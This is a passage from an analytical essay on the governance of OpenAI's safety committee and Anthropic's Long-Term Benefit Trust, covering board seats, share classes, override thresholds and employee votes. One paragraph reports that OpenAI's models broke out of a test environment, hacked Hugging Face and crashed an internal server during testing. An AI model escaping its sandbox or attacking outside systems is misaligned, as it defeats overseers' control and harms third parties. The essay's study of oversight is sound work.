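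Robert Weissman of Public Citizen goes further than Aprill. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But the 2023 dismissal was at least an attempt to do so, and evidence given in 2026 suggests that the committee has had some effect.

### The committee at work

Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates makes the first decision about whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene.

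In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had "formally requested a delay" of a model twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the committee has real authority, because managers changed their plans when it asked. But Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted or what they cost, and people readily accept a short delay that costs little. A halt of several months while a competitor took OpenAI's customers would test the committee's authority much more.

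On the same day, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a different impression. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor answered that the business was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This was a fair answer about research staff, since the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier, but it left out the committee's responsibility for safety. OpenAI's website, however, describes the business as controlled by the foundation. An employee could therefore have found support for believing that either the business or the foundation was in charge.

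An incident that summer showed how much the committee depends on what managers tell it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Not For Private Gain's account, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed it and resumed testing three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

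OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but by early September had not said whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. If it did not, it could not use its right to intervene when it mattered, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict for an uninformed superior. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had any staff of their own. The foundation could give them staff without anyone's permission. If it disagrees with the business about what staff and resources it reasonably needs from the business, the California memorandum lets the foundation's board decide.

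The incident also exposed a possible gap in the committee's powers. The models did the damage during testing, before any release. The undertakings let the committee oversee development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure they name is halting a release. The committee could argue that its approval right also covers training and testing, but managers could dispute this, and the contract that might settle the question is not public.

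In August OpenAI paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, until it had better security. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The company announced these decisions as its own, and no public evidence shows whether the committee pressed for them.

### Before a share listing

A stock market listing would give OpenAI a reason to reopen the terms. In June 2026, Fried speculated to Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure depressed the share price, saying "it wouldn’t surprise me." As of early September, Not For Private Gain knew of no change to the business's charter and no transaction that would have required notice. It asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contract would survive a listing.

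The California memorandum does not make the foundation's rights expire when the business lists its shares. New shares would dilute the foundation's financial stake, making it slightly easier for shareholders to remove directors, but would not affect its Class N rights. Investors would therefore be buying shares in a company whose directors they cannot choose, and some would want a discount.

If OpenAI asked for looser terms, staff might not hear of it for some time, because the foundation has to notify the attorneys general but not employees or the public. An engineer could still believe that the committee had the powers published in 2025 while lawyers were already negotiating to weaken them.

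## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect four of the company's seven directors, enough in principle to replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If managers ignored the Trust, it could rely only on that share, a private trust agreement and whatever support it could win inside the company, whereas OpenAI's foundation can turn to two attorneys general. No open conflict has yet tested the Trust's power, and people who have studied the same documents disagree about how much it really has.

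### One share and five trustees

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in Anthropic's 2021 investment documents. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company and outside lawyers used the time to look for weaknesses in the plan. Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, calling it an experiment that the company was not yet ready to recommend to others.

Anthropic's charter created a class of stock, Class T, that only the Trust holds. This stock lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors they could elect rose in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised money, and it had to reach a majority of the board within four years.

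Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. Trustees have no financial interest in the company and serve one-year terms. Short terms make it easy to replace a poorly chosen trustee, but they also mean that the only trustee who wants to confront the company needs the other trustees' votes to keep the seat.

Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. Paul Christiano, another of the five, recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees then as the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think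 tank. One seat was empty.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers fit that description. Bernanke, for example, probably knows more than most engineers about making unpopular decisions in a crisis, but he would need someone else to tell him whether a model was dangerous.

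Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events, for instance by making sure that managers tested models for catastrophic risks before rushing to market. It did not expect the Trust to take part in ordinary business. The company must also warn the Trust before taking certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an October account by a pseudonymous writer, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example.

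Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 description mentions only notice of such decisions, which does not include the power to block them, so the trustees would probably have to block them through the directors they elect.

### An override with unpublished terms

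In 2023 Anthropic also disclosed a "failsafe" that would let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience with the structure and more would be at stake.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, pointed out in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that Anthropic had not published the details of this clause or shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. If a few large investors could reach the threshold together, the Trust would last only as long as they tolerated it.

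He then got the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Changing the Trust's terms required either 85% of all general voting power, excluding the Trust's own, or a combination that included half of the earliest preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. He wrote in the same post that his concerns still stood in some form, but that finding nothing worse was slightly reassuring.

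An 85% threshold is hard to reach because anyone who controls a little over 15% of the votes can block the change. Investors angry about a dismissal would have needed nearly everyone else to join them. The preferred stock route looks easier, since a small number of investment funds could hold most of that stock.

Stein-Perlman also worried that the company and some long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement against the trustees. Someone independent told him that this was a normal feature of Delaware law and applied only if the trustees broke the rules. He welcomed the answer but had not verified it.

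The charter had changed by October 2026. loops found no clause in the new version that would let other shareholders override the Trust, since converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority. loops therefore presumed that any override was in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, which might bind the Trust to choose directors in certain ways, was not public either.

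In the illustrative model, an employee has to estimate the chance that someone will override the oversight body. An Anthropic employee would have had to guess at terms that the trustees and the company's lawyers could look up, so a confident remark from one of those lawyers would have strongly influenced her estimate.

### From a minority to four seats out of seven

The Trust was slow to use its rights. By 2025 critics were complaining that it had chosen to leave one board seat empty for almost a year, although filling it would have given directors elected by the Trust a majority. An Anthropic employee answered that the rules set no deadline and that a few months was a reasonable time to find the right person. Another commenter, who had prepared papers for company boards, added that trustees might keep a list of emergency appointees and prefer to wait for a better candidate.

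That defence is reasonable when there is no dispute, but an emergency list is a poor substitute for directors who already know the company. A director who joins during a dispute has no relationships with the staff and has to learn everything from the two sides.

The board later grew to seven seats, and in April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. By May the Trust had filled all four of its seats. Then one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest. According to loops, the trustees had still not replaced him as of 7 October.

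The vacancy left the board with three directors chosen by the Trust (Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell) and three others (the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi). The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he would have had over his own dismissal. Even then, the Trust's three directors could not have dismissed him by themselves, because three votes out of six are not a majority. With the fourth seat filled, the Trust's directors could have outvoted the others four to three if they all agreed.

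If one of the four directors refused, the trustees could replace that director and the board could vote again, but everyone would then know that a vote to dismiss Dario Amodei was coming. His sister, Daniela Amodei, also chairs the board, so she would chair the meeting to dismiss him.

Critics also doubt that part-time directors with careers in large companies would challenge a successful chief executive. In one counterexample, Market Basket's three outside directors, who owed their seats to the chief executive's sisters, spent months preparing to dismiss him.

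### What the founders and employees gained in the listing

Anthropic filed confidentially for a share listing at the start of June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. In September the company asked shareholders to give its seven co-founders collective control of most votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), followed on 26 October and sets out five classes of stock.

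| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| **N** | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| **T** | The Trust | Election and removal of most directors | None |
| **F** | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters and the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
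| **E** | Employees, except the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |

The founders and the Trust choose the whole board between them, but their powers are separate. The founders cannot use their 50.1% of the general votes to fill the Trust's majority of seats, and the Trust has no say in ordinary shareholder votes.

The founders' control does not depend on how many ordinary shares they own. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares. A company fund holds 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, so there are roughly 17 billion shares and the seven founders together own about 10% of them. They have each promised to give away 80% of their stake. They would then own about 2% of the company but still hold just over half the votes through the Class F share.

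A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

The Trust then becomes much more important, because its Class T share has no expiry date and would let it keep choosing most of the board after the founders had gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that directors would also start to serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over a board quickly. Anthropic has also prepared for the Class T share to change hands or disappear, in which case rules protecting the company's public purpose would still bind the directors.

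Because the Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and need not have an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The Trust is meant to check the company's managers, but its control of the board has also given them a legal basis for accepting less independence elsewhere.

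### When employees can vote against the Trust

Anthropic states on the cover of the prospectus that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the company's directors. That word leaves room for exceptions, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together.

Anthropic warns public investors that they will generally be unable to affect any stockholder vote or the election of directors. They cannot override the Trust by themselves. Even if the old 85% threshold had survived the listing and the Class F share counted towards it, the founders alone could block an override, but they would need about 70% of the remaining votes to pass one.

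This changes an argument from the Ben & Jerry's case. Fried and Reiter expected an override held by investors to keep Anthropic's trustees from acting recklessly. Investors lose money if the trustees go too far, but a founder who faces dismissal has a more personal reason to want an override. The managers whom the Trust is supposed to check are among the people best placed to use the new override.

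How much this weakens the Trust depends on what can trigger a staff vote. A rule that let the board send any appointment or removal to the staff would be a much stronger override than one that covered only changes to the Trust's basic powers. Anthropic's phrase "certain limited matters" suggests a narrow rule, as does *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), which describes Class E as voting on "specified protections". But even a narrow rule could cover the decision that matters most in a crisis.

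The OpenAI staff's letter had no legal force, but it worked because the directors believed its signers would leave. If Anthropic's employees can vote a decision down, their opposition makes the decision more likely to be overridden as well as harder to carry out.

This effect could be large in the illustrative model. The original example assumed a fixed 10% chance of an override, and the order had a 44.5% chance of standing after a damaging public statement. If the chance of an override instead rises to 60% when most employees oppose the order, the order's chance of standing after the statement falls to 27%. Even if everyone then complied, that chance could rise only to 40%, which is too low for anyone to comply under the model's payoffs.

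A formal vote might also help the Trust. In a vote between two outcomes, one employee's vote matters only if the others are evenly split, so she can vote for the result she prefers without guessing what they will do. If the ballot is secret, nobody can punish her for her choice. OpenAI's open letter gave its staff neither protection.

Employees may still have to guess what their colleagues will do, because they may care about what happens after the vote. An engineer might agree with the Trust but expect the best researchers to leave with the chief executive. She could then vote for him in order to save the company, much as Ilya Sutskever signed the OpenAI employees' letter.

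### The reassurance after OpenAI's crisis

The argument about whether Anthropic has downplayed the Trust goes back to a 2024 article in TIME. According to TIME, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, had been assuring investors that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. The magazine concluded that the Trust "ultimately has a limited influence on the company". The Trust would eventually choose most of the directors, but TIME expected them to face much the same incentives as the rest of the board.

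In 2025 an Anthropic employee and an outside critic argued online about the Trust. The employee had listed things that would make him resign, including the abolition of the Trust without a good replacement. The critic replied that the Trust did not seem to provide meaningful oversight and that Anthropic's leaders had a great deal of influence over who joined the board.

The employee called this simply false. He wrote that leaders might have influence, but that formal control of the board was very different from influence. The Trust's shares entitled it to appoint a majority, and nobody could change that without its approval, except through some extremely difficult amendments. He also said that TIME had confused incentives with duties. All directors have the same legal duties, but those chosen by the Trust would probably own far less of the company than the chief executive does.

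The critic accepted that the Trust had strong legal power and thought TIME had probably got this wrong. But he suspected that Anthropic had wanted the article to calm its investors, and he objected that the company had not corrected it. He argued that even a mistaken impression of weakness could weaken the Trust, because an institution's power depends partly on how people see it, and he gave OpenAI's board as an example.

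The employee and the critic were mostly arguing about different things. The employee defended the Trust's formal authority, which the critic did not deny. The critic worried that other people might read the article and believe it. His own opinion of the Trust's legal rights had not changed, but he still expected the article to do harm. The theory of common knowledge predicts this pattern, since a person can disbelieve a remark and still act on the expectation that others will believe it.

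Israel's assurance may also have been true when he gave it. The Trust was still gaining board seats in stages and does not seem to have had the right to choose a majority yet, so the directors it chose could not have dismissed anyone by themselves. Anthropic's investors also elected a director of their own, while OpenAI's investors had no vote. A lawyer could point out these differences without suggesting that the Trust would never act.

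TIME's readers could not easily tell whether they were reading a description of the law or a promise about how the trustees would behave. Anthropic could have explained the difference, but doing so would have meant telling nervous investors that the trustees would one day be able to replace the chief executive.

There is no evidence that the article changed what Anthropic's employees expected of one another. The one employee known to have discussed it thought it was wrong and said he would resign to defend the Trust. But he knew the charter well, and the model predicts that public remarks affect such people least, so a new recruit who had read only TIME would be a better test.

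### What the chief executive could promise

The critic suggested several ways to strengthen the Trust. One was for Dario Amodei to tell staff clearly that he would not manoeuvre aggressively against the board or the Trust if they tried to remove him, and that employees should not join any effort to undermine the board's legal power. The critic admitted that outsiders could not verify a promise made inside the company, but thought it would still constrain Amodei, because the staff's loyalty was a major source of his power.

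The model supports this idea because a promise not to resist can raise expected compliance and reduce what employees gain by defying an order. The critic doubted that Amodei had made such a promise but conceded that he might have.

The November listing makes a useful promise from Amodei more complicated, because he would have to say how he would use his part of the founders' vote and whether he would ask employees to vote against the Trust. His promise alone would not cover the other six founders, who could overrule the Trust with the employees' help while he stayed silent. All seven could promise to use the override only in a named situation, such as a trustee breaking the law. Employees could then clearly recognise when the founders had broken their promise.

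The critic's other proposals would burden the company less. The Trust could employ its own staff, and at least one trustee could serve full time. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, could report directly to the trustees. Ideally, this person would work for the Trust, own no Anthropic shares, and could not be fired by Anthropic. These changes would help the trustees know when a decision was necessary, while a chief executive's promise makes people more willing to follow the Trust's decisions.

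### What investors, the public and staff heard

Before the prospectus appeared, Anthropic's executives talked to potential investors about fast-growing revenue and improving technology. Bilanz contrasts this with the Trust, whose terms Anthropic had not disclosed. The prospectus was much blunter. A company can face lawsuits over a misleading prospectus, so its lawyers have good reason to spell out anything investors may later complain about.

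Popular AI reports that Anthropic also states in the document that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. This accurately describes a body that works by choosing directors, and it matches the limit Anthropic announced in 2023. Read alone, the statement might suggest that the company was downplaying the Trust again, but the document's cover gives the Trust a majority of the board.

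Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus understates both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That could weaken the Trust indirectly. If the trustees later delayed a profitable model, employees and investors who had read the prospectus might see the delay as a departure from the company's plan.

Investors bought the shares anyway. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a related private sale. The shares closed on 20 November at $88.91, above the offer price of $83. This is some evidence that a company can tell investors plainly about an oversight body's formal power and still raise money. It isn't conclusive, since buyers may have paid so much because they thought the Trust would never act or that the founders could stop it.

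Anthropic described the Trust more confidently to the public, saying when Bernanke joined in June 2026 that it "works to hold Anthropic to its mission". Anthropic also published a farewell from Zachary Robinson, one of the first five trustees, who was grateful that the company remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". Departing board members usually write like this, and he may well have meant it. But while employees have heard trustees praise Anthropic's leaders, they have never heard trustees publicly refuse them anything.

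Anthropic tells the public what the Trust is for and tells investors what it will not do. These statements do not flatly contradict each other, but an employee who reads both may still not know whether her colleagues would accept the dismissal of Dario Amodei.

### Advice on releases and on the safety policy

The trustees have a regular role in safety decisions. According to the employee in the 2025 exchange, they receive reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic releases it. Anthropic also consults them before it changes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require, though the board makes the final decision.

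The employee considered this meaningful oversight. He described the Trust as a backstop that keeps the company committed to its mission but doesn't manage it from day to day. The critic replied that normal board oversight would be far too weak for a company trying to build AI as capable as people, because the possible harm is so much greater.

The reports help with a superior's lack of information, the weakness that Aghion and Tirole identified. But Anthropic's managers write the reports, so the trustees depend on those managers to be candid, as OpenAI's board depended on its own managers in 2023.

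A harder test came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its policy's earlier commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. Some critics saw this as a breach of the policy's spirit, because the company had changed the rule once it became hard to keep. Others could answer that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and followed its own procedure.

The trustees could object when they were consulted, but outsiders cannot tell whether any did. They may have agreed that pausing alone would achieve little, or disliked the change and decided not to fight it. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked for a delay. Outsiders would learn more about the Trust's real authority from one such example at Anthropic than from several years of friendly statements.

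### Three possible positions for the Trust

How the model applies to the Trust depends on what the Trust orders. It needs almost no cooperation to replace one of its own directors. The trustees can vote their share much as the Hershey trust did in 2007, and a Delaware court can rule on who holds the seat. If founders and employees cannot overrule the replacement, talk about the Trust's weakness should hardly affect it.

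An attempt to dismiss the chief executive could fail from the start if the rules let founders and employees easily reverse the dismissal and both groups reliably sided with the chief executive. The Trust would then fail no matter how respectfully Anthropic had spoken about it. However, a majority of the remaining founders has to agree to a reversal, and they might not be united. Five of the seven have no seat on the board and might see a safety dispute differently from the two who do.

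Expectations matter most if the override is narrow or the founders are divided. The Trust's directors could then lawfully appoint a new chief executive, but employees would still decide whether to work for that person. Some, including the employee who said he would resign if the Trust were abolished, have reasons to defend it. Others may have joined because of the founders, and nobody has published a count of either group.

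The new chief executive would face less financial pressure than OpenAI's board did. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so investors could not leave it short of cash within a week. Anthropic's employees would not be waiting for a single share sale, as OpenAI's were, although a falling share price would show all of them at once how investors rated the new chief executive's chances.

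Suppliers of computing power could do more damage. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in the listing, and that Broadcom, which supplies equipment and offers financing to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion. Google's Class N shares give it no vote on a dismissal, but it builds competing models and could offer jobs to a whole team, as Microsoft did in 2023. Employees would be watching to see whether Google made such an offer.
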